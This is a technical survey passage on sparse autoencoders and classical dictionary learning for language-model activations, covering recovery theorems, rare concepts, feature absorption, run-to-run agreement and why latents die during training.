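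With the true dictionary, FISTA handled new combinations at every size. A simple classifier using its codes was about 97% accurate at detecting whether one concept was strongly active. Classifiers using SAE codes did not consistently outperform one trained directly on the activations, and more training data didn't help.

The main cause, however, was the dictionary rather than the encoder. When the group kept an SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, recovery hardly improved, because many of the learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions. In the synthetic results of Nelson and colleagues, by contrast, pursuit on a learned dictionary almost doubled the code overlap. The results differ because a better solver helps only when the atoms are nearly right, and separate AbsTopK runs had agreed closely on their atoms, with a match of 0.935.

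Classical dictionary learning, with FISTA computing the codes, did better on small problems. With up to 500 concepts, it reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for the classifier on raw activations. With 10,000 concepts it failed too, and its codes correlated with the true ones at only about 0.3.

On real activations, the group could only compare how well the codes support text classification. For Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, they learned dictionaries of 16,384 atoms and averaged the accuracy over eight datasets. Classical dictionary learning reached 95.8%, a TopK SAE 94.6%, and the raw activations 95.6%. On the smaller Pythia-70M, all three were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The classical method differs from the SAE in both its dictionary and its solver, so either or both could account for the differences in accuracy. The scores also don't measure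 performance on new combinations of concepts, because no public natural-language benchmark holds out known combinations.

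## Recovering the dictionary, and how often an atom must appear

Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a good solver can't make up for a dictionary whose atoms point in the wrong directions. Learning the atoms is harder than finding codes for a known dictionary, because both factors in Y = DX are unknown. Without a sparsity limit, infinitely many pairs fit, because the dictionary DA with the codes A⁻¹X gives the same data for any invertible matrix A. Even with a limit, the data don't determine the order, sign or length of the atoms, so recovering a dictionary means finding its atoms up to these differences.

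Recovery theorems differ in strength. A uniqueness theorem gives conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data, but no practical way to find it. A local result shows that the true dictionary is a local minimum of the loss, which helps only if training starts near it. A global guarantee shows that a particular algorithm, run from start to finish, recovers the dictionary.

### When only one dictionary fits

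In a companion paper to K-SVD, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved that the dictionary is unique under strict conditions. Every data point must be a noise-free combination of k atoms, any 2k atoms must be linearly independent, and the data must include at least k + 1 points in general position for every possible set of k atoms.

For example, when k = 2, every data point built from the same two atoms lies in the plane through the origin that those atoms span. Any two points lie in some plane through the origin, so they are not evidence that a pair of atoms spans it, but a third point in the same plane is unlikely to be a coincidence. Once the planes are known, the atoms can be recovered as in the proof by Nelson and colleagues, because two planes that share one atom meet in the line along it. If an atom always appears with the same partner, it lies in only one of these planes, and its direction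 within that plane stays undetermined.

The condition on 2k atoms ensures that no data point has two codes. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states this condition in terms of the spark, the smallest number of linearly dependent atoms, which must exceed 2k. The three atoms in the plane have a spark of 3.

The practical obstacle is the number of data points required. The K-SVD test with 50 atoms and three active per point has 19,600 possible supports, so the theorem requires 78,400 points, although Aharon and colleagues used only 1,500. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which any method that reconstructs the data with sparse codes must have found the true dictionary. In *Position*'s version, the number of points that is enough, if they form a suitable set, is k times the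 square of the number of supports, or 1.15 billion in the same example. With a million atoms and 100 active, there are about 10⁴⁴² supports.

*Position* argues that TopK SAEs can recover dictionaries because they enforce sparsity exactly and training reduces the reconstruction error. But its theorem requires zero error, which no SAE reaches on real activations. In the paper's synthetic test, which had 16 atoms in eight dimensions and three active per point, a TopK SAE came close to recovering the dictionary. Its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a ReLU SAE. The test used 50,000 data points, far fewer than the 940,800 the theorem would require.

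*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) extended uniqueness to dictionaries of different sizes. If the data cover every combination of k atoms richly enough, a smaller dictionary can reproduce them exactly only by using at least 2k atoms for some points. The paper's example is someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, that person also needs the word "nosidewalk", so the merged word saves nothing. Merging two atoms helps only if one rarely appears without the other.

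### Algorithms with guarantees

Gribonval and Schnass (2010) needed far fewer data points because they proved a weaker property. They considered dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions and drew the coefficients at random, with every atom equally likely to be active. About n log n data points then make the true dictionary a local minimum of the L1 norm of the codes. Training can still settle on a different dictionary, such as one with merged atoms.

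Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) gave an algorithm that finds such a square dictionary from the data alone. Each row of X records how strongly one atom contributes to every data point. Since D is invertible, X = D⁻¹Y, so every row of X is a combination of the rows of Y. If the atoms are active rarely and independently, combining two rows of X gives a row with nearly twice as many nonzero entries. The sparsest combinations of the rows of Y are therefore the rows of X, and linear programming can find them. Sun, Qu and Wright later allowed many more atoms to be active in each data point, by showing that a suitable loss for finding one row at a time has no bad local minima.

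This approach fails for an overcomplete dictionary, which has no inverse. Arora, Ge and Moitra instead compared pairs of data points. Two points that share an atom tend to have a larger inner product, so the algorithm can group the points that contain the same atom and estimate its direction from the group. Agarwal and colleagues showed that alternating between codes and atoms then converges to the true dictionary if the starting error is at most about 1/k².

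The table gives the main conditions, without constants, for n atoms in m dimensions.

| Result | Dictionary | Active atoms per point | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (uniqueness) | Any 2k atoms independent | k, exactly | k + 1 for every support |
| Hillar and Sommer (uniqueness) | Any 2k atoms independent | At most k | k times the squared number of supports |
| Gribonval and Schnass (local) | n = m, independent atoms, low coherence | Limited by the coherence | n log n |
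| Spielman, Wang and Wright (global) | n = m, independent atoms | Up to √n | n² log² n |
| Sun, Qu and Wright (global) | n = m, independent atoms | A fixed fraction of n | Polynomial in n |
| Arora, Ge and Moitra (global) | n > m, inner products near 1/√m | Below √m, up to a logarithm | (n/k)² log n |
| Agarwal and colleagues (global, with a good start) | n > m, low coherence and restricted isometry | A small power of m | Polynomial in n |

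An SAE has more atoms than dimensions, so the results for square dictionaries don't apply. The results for overcomplete dictionaries allow too few active atoms. For activations with 768 dimensions, √m is about 28, so 40 active latents are too many even before accounting for constants and logarithms. In *DB-KSVD*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) also note that the assumptions behind Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee typically fail in practice.

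The global guarantees also assume that the supports are random, so that all atoms appear about equally often and in many combinations. This is the least realistic of the assumptions for language.

### A billion tokens and a million atoms

If N data points each use k of n atoms, and all atoms are equally common, each atom appears about Nk/n times. With one billion tokens, a million atoms and 100 active atoms per token, each atom appears about 100,000 times. A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens appears only about ten times in that dataset, and would need about ten trillion tokens to appear 100,000 times.

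A simple way to estimate an atom is to average the data points that contain it. Suppose we already know which points these are, all active atoms have equal strength, and the other 99 atoms in each point behave like random noise. After r appearances, the average has a cosine of 1/√(1 + 99/r) with the true atom. This is 0.9995 for 100,000 appearances but only 0.30 for ten. Reaching a cosine of 0.7 takes about 95 appearances, and reaching 0.95 takes about 920.

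If the dictionary already contains the other atoms, subtracting them first reduces the noise. If a sixth of their squared length remains as noise, roughly the unexplained share in the TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, ten appearances give a cosine of 0.61 between the estimated and true atom. Learning common atoms well therefore helps recover rare ones, but ten examples still give only a rough estimate.

It also matters which other atoms an atom occurs with. With random supports, any two of the million atoms occur together about ten times in a billion tokens, so nearly every pair occurs at least once. The rare concept occurs with at most 990 other atoms. That could still be enough, because two random supports that contain it share a second atom only about 1% of the time. Almost any two would therefore have only the rare concept in common, which isolates it as the theorem of Nelson and colleagues requires.

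Real text is less varied. If all ten tokens come from discussions of one obscure chemical, they probably also share atoms for the language, the subject and the writing style. The concept's own atom then fits the data no better than the sum of that atom and the shared ones. More text of the same kind wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, but a single mention in a very different context might.

Even a perfect latent for this concept would have a 90% chance of counting as dead under a window of 10 million tokens.

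### Unequal frequencies and limited places

Even with unlimited data, a rare atom may not be learned, because a dictionary that is too small has to leave some atoms out. Peng and colleagues proved a condition for this case that depends on T, the total frequency of all true atoms except the n most frequent, where n is now the size of the learned dictionary. If an atom's frequency is at least a constant times T, every dictionary whose loss is within a fixed factor of the best possible contains a close match for it.

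The reasoning is that a dictionary of size n could leave out only the rarest atoms, with an error of roughly T. Missing an atom whose frequency is much higher than T would cause a larger error. The theorem assumes that the activations follow the sparse model exactly, that the learned codes have the right number of active atoms, and that, for any two atoms, each often appears without the other.

The number of atoms the theorem guarantees will be recovered depends on how quickly atom frequencies fall with rank. If they fall as one over the square of the rank, that number grows like √n, where n is the number of live latents, so quadrupling the live latents doubles it. Word frequencies fall more slowly, roughly as one over the rank. If the frequencies of ten million atoms fell the same way, the atoms beyond the first 131,072 would together be 4.3 times as frequent as the most common atom. The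 theorem would then guarantee recovery of even the most common atom only if its unspecified constant were below about 0.23. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

Synthetic tests in *Position* show how SAEs divide latents among concepts. The data had ten groups of 80 concepts, with unequal frequencies, and the SAE had only 80 latents for all 800. The number of latents a group received grew as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group ten times as common as another received about 25 times as many. Rare groups therefore received fewer latents than they would have in proportion to their frequency.

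Under the recovery condition, larger dictionaries should also keep the common atoms of smaller ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and matched directions using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, whereas principal components shared at most 15%. These results support the idea of a common core, but whole-text embeddings may be easier to decompose than a language model's activations at single tokens.

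### Concepts that imply one another

Hierarchies systematically violate the requirement that each atom appear with varying sets of other atoms. Every labrador is a dog, so an atom for "labrador" never appears without the one for "dog". Suppose both atoms have a coefficient of one whenever they are active. Subtracting the "labrador" row from the "dog" row then leaves a row that is active only for other dogs. This row is sparser than the original "dog" row, so the method of Spielman and colleagues selects it instead.

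An L1 penalty creates the same incentive in an SAE. Let "dog" be the direction (1, 0) and "labrador" (0, 1), so that a labrador gives the activation (1, 1). Separate latents reconstruct this activation with an L1 penalty of 2, while a single latent along (1, 1)/√2 reconstructs it with a penalty of about 1.41. The "dog" latent still handles the other breeds, so the dictionary is no larger and the reconstruction is still perfect. But the "dog" latent no longer fires for labradors, a failure called feature absorption.

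Dorrell proved that this is a general property of optimal dictionaries with an L1 penalty and nonnegative codes. At a local optimum, no latent can fire only when another does unless their atoms point in the same direction. He checked an SAE trained on the small language model GPT-2's activations on ordinary web text and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. The same SAE violated the condition on French and German text and on computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loanwords was active whenever a grammatical latent was. The concepts a dictionary separates therefore depend on how they combine in its training data.

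Peng and colleagues reached a more hopeful result by limiting the number of active atoms instead of penalising their size. They studied families with one general concept and two specific ones, and proved that a large enough dictionary recovers when each of them is active if the family is common enough. The directions remain partly ambiguous. For a general atom a with coefficient x and a specific atom b with coefficient z,

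xa + zb = (x + λz)a + z(b − λa)

for every λ ≥ 0. The latents fire on the same inputs whatever the value of λ, but the specific atom changes direction. A comparison of atoms alone could therefore miss a concept that the dictionary detects correctly.

Their experiments partly support this. As the SAE grew, a latent for texts beginning with "a" became less accurate because latents for beginnings such as "ab" activated on some of those texts instead. Its accuracy improved again in the largest SAEs. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest. An overly strict sparsity limit may therefore cause much of the splitting, but their theorem assumes that the user knows the right limit.

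### Nonnegative codes and dependent directions

Many classical proofs rely on random signs to cancel the contributions of other atoms on average. This cancellation fails for SAE latents because their values are nonnegative. Nonnegative codes also change the number of atoms needed. Dorrell solved the case of a single varying quantity and found that the quantity gets one latent if it stays at its minimum more than half the time, and otherwise two latents with opposite directions. One classical atom can therefore correspond to two latents, neither of which is redundant.

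Some concepts may also share a small set of dimensions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues tested this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) with 100 synthetic atoms in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in one plane. SAEs trained from different random seeds recovered the 80 general atoms almost perfectly. Atoms in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, although the runs agreed much better on the plane itself. Any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent, so the uniqueness condition fails when two or more atoms can be active at once. More data can locate the plane more precisely but won't necessarily determine which directions within it are the atoms.

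### Data without true atoms

The theorems so far assume that a true dictionary exists. Dorrell also asked what an optimal dictionary looks like for arbitrary data, and the answer depends on the dictionary's size. If two atoms are active for one data point, a new atom pointing along their combined contribution can replace both with the same accuracy and a lower L1 penalty, as in the labrador example. With unlimited atoms, one optimal solution therefore has a separate atom for every data point. So the fact that latents keep splitting as an SAE grows is not evidence that the model represents ever finer concepts.

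Splitting can stop earlier if many data points lie in the same direction from the SAE's offset b. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points that formed a cross in the plane, and only four latents became active, one for each arm.

He also derived a test for whether more latents could help. With the penalty written as 2λ‖z‖₁, a new latent that points along a residual of length r reduces the squared error at a rate of 2r and adds to the penalty at a rate of 2λ. If every residual is at most λ long and the solution is a local optimum, it is also a global one, and adding dead latents doesn't change that. If any residual is longer than λ, a new latent could lower the loss, though possibly by fitting noise. The test assumes ideal codes, so an ordinary SAE encoder might fail to use the new latent.

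### Agreement between training runs

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, but researchers can check whether separate training runs find the same one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the latents of two runs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by atom. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

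By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with 131,072 latents on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in no other run. Many of these were interpretable, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run evidently misses meaningful concepts that another finds. Agreement fell as the number of latents grew and rose with longer training.

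*Position* reports a much higher figure for Pythia-160M, an average cosine of 0.80 between matched atoms. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because this average includes partial matches and leaves out encoder directions. The SAEs also had half as many latents and used the training settings that gave the highest agreement. The paper's breakdown by firing rate is more informative than the average.

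| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Training used 500 million tokens, so the rarest group fired roughly 50 to 1,200 times. A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would have appeared about five times, which is below the range of the table.

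Rarity doesn't explain all the disagreement between runs. Paulo and Belrose found many latents that fired more often than the shared ones but had no counterpart in other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and called a latent unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. About 10% of latents were unstable, and 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, or about 1.8 million times in a billion training tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Extending training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

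Dependent directions could account for part of this remainder. The unstable atoms occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and these dimensions were similar from run to run. Some of the difference in dimensions is expected because there were far fewer unstable atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues present the mechanism as one possible cause and do not claim that it explains every unstable latent. When they repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, so the agreement between runs on the real model reflects something the model learned.

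Agreement between runs is still only indirect evidence of recovery. Two runs can make the same mistake, such as leaving labradors out of the "dog" latent, and they can disagree even when both are nearly right. When *Position* gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 synthetic atoms, the true atoms had close matches, with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77 because the spare latents settled differently each time.

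### K-SVD on language-model activations

If SAEs were failing mainly because of gradient descent or their simple encoders, a classical algorithm should do clearly better on the same data. Valentin and colleagues made this comparison possible by speeding up K-SVD. Their version, DB-KSVD, computes the inner products between atoms once and reuses them in the coding stage. It updates a small batch of atoms in parallel, shares the results before starting the next batch, and processes the activations 65,536 at a time. A run with 4,096 atoms on 2.6 million activations from Gemma-2-2B took about eight minutes, compared with their estimate of over 30 days for ordinary K-SVD.

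DB-KSVD beat the standard ReLU SAE on almost all of the six measures used from SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs, and was generally competitive with newer SAEs. The measures include how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions and whether single latents detect given concepts. DB-KSVD was weaker on automated interpretability, in which a language model describes a latent and the benchmark tests whether the description predicts when the latent fires.

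Duplicated atoms may be one reason. Many atoms in the DB-KSVD dictionaries were almost identical to another atom, especially when few atoms were active per data point. A variant that learns the dictionary in successive groups, each fitted to the residual of the previous ones, reduced this overlap and improved interpretability, but it preserved the model's predictions slightly less well.

Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different methods may score alike because both are close to the theoretical limit. Replacing gradient descent and a one-pass encoder with this form of K-SVD brings no large gain on the benchmark, which counts against the idea that a poor optimiser explains most of the SAEs' shortcomings. The similar scores don't establish a limit, however, because both methods use the same sparse model and can get stuck in solutions of similar quality.

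Low loss and good benchmark scores are both possible without recovering the dictionary, so SAEs with similar scores may have different atoms. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was close to the reference even at 5 million tokens, and concept detection was broadly unchanged. Yet by Paulo and Belrose's standard, only 2% of the latents matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million. Two full-length runs would not match completely either, but the rise from 2% to 29% is far larger than the change in reconstruction.

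The benchmark is least informative about rare concepts. Valentin and colleagues cite a lower bound by Jung and colleagues under which the required number of data points grows with the square of the dictionary's size, so going from 4,096 to 16,384 atoms would take 16 times as much data. Valentin and colleagues used the same 2.6 million activations for both sizes, and their indicators did not improve further when they added more. A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens has a 97% chance of being absent from a sample of 2.6 million. DB-KSVD could hardly have learned such a concept, and missing it would barely affect the scores.

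## Why latents die in sparse autoencoders

A dictionary can lack a concept because the concept was too rare to learn. Latents can also die for reasons unrelated to how often concepts occur, and in some SAEs most latents are dead before training begins.

Gradient descent adjusts a latent only while it fires. Let e = y − ŷ be the residual, and let w, c and d be a latent's encoder direction, bias and atom. The latent's pre-activation, which is its input to the ReLU, is w·(y − b) + c. When the latent fires, training raises its value if e·d is positive, because more of the atom would reduce the error, and lowers it if e·d is negative.

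A silent latent can therefore return only if something outside it changes. Simon and colleagues distinguish two cases. A latent is dead by ReLU if its pre-activation is negative on every input. Only the shared offset b can bring it back, because b still receives gradients from the live latents. A latent is dead by TopK if its pre-activation is sometimes positive but never among the k largest, and it can return when the other latents' values fall.

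### A constant offset in the activations

Let μ be the average activation. Training usually starts with c at zero. If b is zero too, the pre-activation splits into a constant part and a varying part:

w·y = w·μ + w·(y − μ).

In an example from Simon and colleagues, one coordinate is always near 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If a latent has a weight of −0.01 on the large coordinate, that coordinate contributes about −10 to its pre-activation on every input. The other coordinates can't realistically offset this, so the latent is effectively dead. A latent with a weight of +0.01 fires on every input. Only latents almost perpendicular to the mean μ fire on some inputs and not others.

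The group measures the severity of the offset as γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. The share of latents that are dead at the start follows in four steps:

1. Encoder directions start as random unit vectors in m dimensions. Across latents, the constant part is then roughly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖μ‖/√m.
2. For a single latent, the varying part has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√m across inputs.
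3. Over N inputs, the largest upward fluctuation is about C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 inputs, C is 4.26.
4. A latent is dead by ReLU if its constant part lies further below zero than this largest fluctuation can reach. The share of such latents is Φ(−C/γ).

The number of dimensions cancels out, so the same formula applies to small and large models.

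Under TopK, a latent must exceed a threshold higher than zero to be active. When γ is large, the constant parts almost entirely determine the ranking, so TopK selects nearly the same k latents on every input. The threshold is then t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) standard deviations above the average constant part, and the share of latents that never exceed it is Φ(t − C/γ). This share includes the latents that are dead under ReLU.

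For γ = 10, with 64 of 8,192 latents active, t is 2.42. The formulas give Φ(−0.426), or about 34%, for the share of latents that never rise above zero, and Φ(1.99), or about 98%, for the share that never reach the top 64. So most of the latents that do rise above zero still never reach the top 64.

| γ | Dead by ReLU | Dead in total under TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 10 | 34% | 98% |
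| 20 | 42% | 99% |
| Limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The window length matters little here, but a great deal for rare latents. With ten million inputs instead of 100,000, C rises to 5.20 and the shares at γ = 10 fall only to about 30% and 97%.

### How well the formulas hold

Simon and colleagues tested the prediction on 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation between γ and the share of latents dead at the start was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. On synthetic data, where they could set γ directly, deaths always rose with γ, whether they changed the mean or the spread.

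Measuring γ on real data required first rescaling all tokens to a common length. A token's length doesn't affect how the latents rank on it, but a few very long tokens inflate σ and hide the offset. Without rescaling, γ correlated negatively with death (−0.61) across the layers of one image model, DINOv3-7B.

The formula for death by ReLU also overestimates the number of dead latents when activations have heavy tails. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the largest fluctuation was typically 8.0 standard deviations instead of the expected 4.3, which was large enough to activate some latents that the formula counts as dead.

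### Why training repairs the offset slowly

Deaths caused by TopK are easier to reverse. In synthetic experiments with γ = 20, most of these latents returned within about 200,000 training steps, even with b fixed. The latents best aligned with μ first develop large values as they learn to reconstruct it. Their values then shrink, which lowers the threshold for entering the top k and lets other latents in.

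The same drop pushes some live latents below zero, so they become dead by ReLU. These new deaths offset about half of the recoveries at γ = 20 and nearly all of them at γ = 30 and above. The number of dead latents can therefore stay steady despite a large turnover. In one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of latents dead by TopK fell by 79 percentage points while the share dead by ReLU rose by 76.

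Latents that are dead because ReLU zeroes them can recover only once b approaches μ. None of them recovered when b was frozen. When b was trained, it reached about 99% of μ within 200,000 steps for γ up to 5, but only 90% after two million steps for γ = 20. For γ of 30 or more, it reached 50–70%, and 75–90% of all latents were still dead.

One reason is that b starts far from μ, and Adam, the usual optimiser, moves a parameter by only about one learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.0001, b needs ten million steps to reach a mean of 1,000. An encoder weight on the same coordinate can change by 0.01 in 100 steps, which shifts the pre-activation by 10. The live latents therefore learn to reconstruct μ long before b reaches it, leaving little error for b to correct. When Simon and colleagues froze all the latents, b reached 99% of μ within 120,000 steps.

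Recovery therefore depends on the absolute size of the offset as well as on γ. AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, and one layer of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and both started with about 98% of latents dead, as the formula predicts. But AlphaFold3's mean activation is 160 times as long as that of the ESM3 layer, and after the same amount of training, 98% of its latents were still dead, compared with 83% for ESM3.

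### Subtracting the mean

The remedy is to start b at the centre of the activations, which has the same effect as subtracting the mean from the data and removes the constant part for every latent. This cut the share of latents dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. In a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training, but almost none were when b started at the centre. This result is stronger evidence for the cause than the correlations across layers because it comes from an intervention.

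The choice of centre can affect how many latents are dead at the start. Simon and colleagues use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, because a few extreme tokens barely move it. The choice made no practical difference for 15 of the 19 models. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, however, 55% of latents were dead at the start without centring, 89% when b started at the ordinary mean, and none when b started at the geometric median.

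Centring alone isn't enough to prevent dead latents, because Gao and colleagues initialised b at the geometric median and could still lose most of their latents without their other countermeasures.

### Activations confined to a few directions

Latents can also fail to make the top k on every input when the mean is zero. As an extreme case, suppose all activations lie on a line through the origin, y = su, where the direction u is fixed and the number s varies. The pre-activation of each latent is then s(w·u). TopK selects the k latents with the largest w·u whenever s is positive and the k with the smallest w·u whenever s is negative, so at most 2k latents ever fire. With k = 64 and 8,192 latents, at least 98.4% are dead.

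The genome model Evo1 comes close to this case. In the layer that Simon and colleagues studied, four of 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance. With centring, 73% of latents were dead at the start of training and about 58% were still dead at the end.

Effective rank measures how evenly the variance is spread across directions. It is the exponential of the entropy of each direction's share of the variance, so it equals the number of dimensions when all directions vary equally. The table gives the percentage of latents dead at the start in selected layers.

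| Model and layer | Effective rank, % of dimensions | Unprocessed | Centred | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1, layer 14 | 0.07 | 95.9 | 73.0 | 0.0 |
| ESM3, layer 1 | 1.44 | 98.9 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| AlphaFold3 | 8.13 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 18 | 31.09 | 10.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ModernBERT, layer 5 | 37.63 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 45.53 | 32.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Centring was enough to prevent substantial latent death in all three language models in the table. Simon and colleagues found substantial deaths after centring only where the effective rank was below about 2% of the number of dimensions.

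### Whitening

Whitening removes the imbalance between directions. If the covariance matrix of the activations is EΛEᵀ, with the principal components in E and their variances in Λ, the whitened activation is

Λ^(−1/2) Eᵀ(y − μ).

Whitening subtracts the mean, rotates the data onto the principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation. Every direction then has a variance of one, so no latent has an advantage because it points along a high-variance direction. Rescaling each original coordinate separately is less effective because it leaves the correlations between coordinates in place. On Evo1, this rescaling reduced the share of dead latents from 73% to 49%, while whitening reduced it to zero.

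However, whitening can change what the SAE learns to reconstruct. If training measures the error on whitened data, a direction that had a thousandth of another's variance now counts as much as the other, even if it contains mostly noise. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, instead convert the output back to the original scale before computing the loss.

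They tested this on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. For TopK SAEs, whitening lowered explained variance from 0.84 to 0.79 but raised the accuracy of detecting a concept with a single latent from 0.75 to 0.81. None of their five measures counts dead latents, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from more live latents or from better directions.

### Starting inside the active subspace

A less extreme form of low rank is common in language models. Researchers often train SAEs on the output of an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, or on the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output (unrelated to the residual of a sparse code). In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual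 stream. They computed the rank from standard deviations instead of variances, which gives higher figures, so the 2% threshold doesn't apply to these percentages.

In Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs on attention outputs had many more dead latents. Wang and colleagues proposed active-subspace initialisation, which projects the starting atoms onto the leading principal components (normally 768 of 4,096) and copies them to the encoder. With 32,768 latents and 50 active, this reduced the average number of dead latents from 16,144 to 4. Random subspaces of the same size made training worse, so the choice of directions matters.

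In SAEs with a million latents, the share of dead latents fell from 87% to below 1%, but only with both the new initialisation and a different optimiser, SparseAdam. With the initialisation alone, many latents still died.

A small calculation suggests why the starting directions matter. Suppose all the variance lies in 768 of 4,096 dimensions. A random unit vector then has 19% of its squared length in those dimensions. A latent that fires early receives gradients and can turn into this subspace, which raises its pre-activations by a factor of up to √(4,096/768), or about 2.3. Latents that haven't fired don't get this increase. This resembles Perrinet's account, in which atoms that improve first are then selected more often.

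Wang and colleagues do not establish the cause, and their data contain an exception to the link between effective rank and dead latents. In residual-stream SAEs with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at a time, 7% of latents were dead at layer 7, 46% at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23, although the effective ranks of these layers differed by less than 2%.

An offset may be part of the explanation, because these SAEs started with b at zero. The new initialisation could also have reduced the offset, because it uses the principal components of centred data and so removes any part of μ that lies outside the chosen directions. A comparison that also centred the baseline would separate the two effects.

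The method has limits. It left 5,308 of 32,768 latents dead at layer 7, whose attention output has the lowest effective rank of the three. It also brought little benefit when training began with many active latents and gradually reduced their number, apparently because the directions drifted out of the subspace in the meantime. On Evo1, where one or two directions dominate, a subspace of 768 dimensions contains the same imbalance as the full space.

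### Deaths that begin during training

An SAE that starts with every latent alive can still lose some later. A high learning rate can make a latent overshoot, leaving its pre-activation below zero on every input. In synthetic tests by Simon and colleagues, changing the learning rate alone could raise the share of dead latents from almost zero to over 90%. Gao and colleagues noticed informally that the number of dead latents fell when they lowered the learning rate late in training.

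A sparsity penalty can also kill latents. With the loss ‖e‖² + λ‖z‖₁, training lowers the value of an active latent whenever its atom d explains too little of the residual e, meaning that 2e·d is less than λ. Such a latent declines until it stops firing, then stays inactive. In a centred ReLU SAE on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the largest penalty that Simon and colleagues tried killed about 80% of the latents.

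Under TopK, a small k has a similar effect because fewer latents can be active on each input. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, found more dead latents when only 15 were active on average, even with AuxK. Many of the dead latents still fired occasionally, but less often than the window required to count as alive. *SynthSAEBench* interpreted this as a sign that training had settled in a poor solution.

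A latent can start to die when its encoder direction doesn't match its atom. If the two directions are unrelated, the latent fires on inputs that its atom doesn't resemble, so e·d is negative about as often as positive. If they start out parallel, early firing usually reduces the error, and the latent receives a gradient that keeps it active. Gao and colleagues attribute most of their reduction in dead latents to the combination of this parallel initialization and AuxK.

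Learned thresholds are another risk. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE that keeps its firing thresholds fixed early in training and then lets them change. At one site in the small language model SmolLM3-3B, training became unstable within a few steps of this switch. The instability arose through the dead latents, and periodically resetting the thresholds of revived latents suppressed it.

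The optimiser's running averages can also cause latents to die. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) reported that networks trained on images with Adam developed neurons that never fired on any training or validation image, and attributed this to stale momentum. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square. With the usual settings, the average gradient fades within tens of steps, but the average square takes thousands.

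When a latent hasn't fired for a long time, Adam's running averages of its gradient and squared gradient are both close to zero. If the latent then fires in a single batch and receives a gradient g, the averages become 0.1g and 0.001g². The resulting step is 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2 times the learning rate, and the gradient average keeps moving the weights in later steps as it decays. In total, one batch moves the weights by about 32 times the learning rate, which could easily stop the latent from firing again. SparseAdam updates the weights and both averages only when the gradient is nonzero, so a latent that rarely fires takes steps of roughly normal size.

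### Long tokens and long encoder directions

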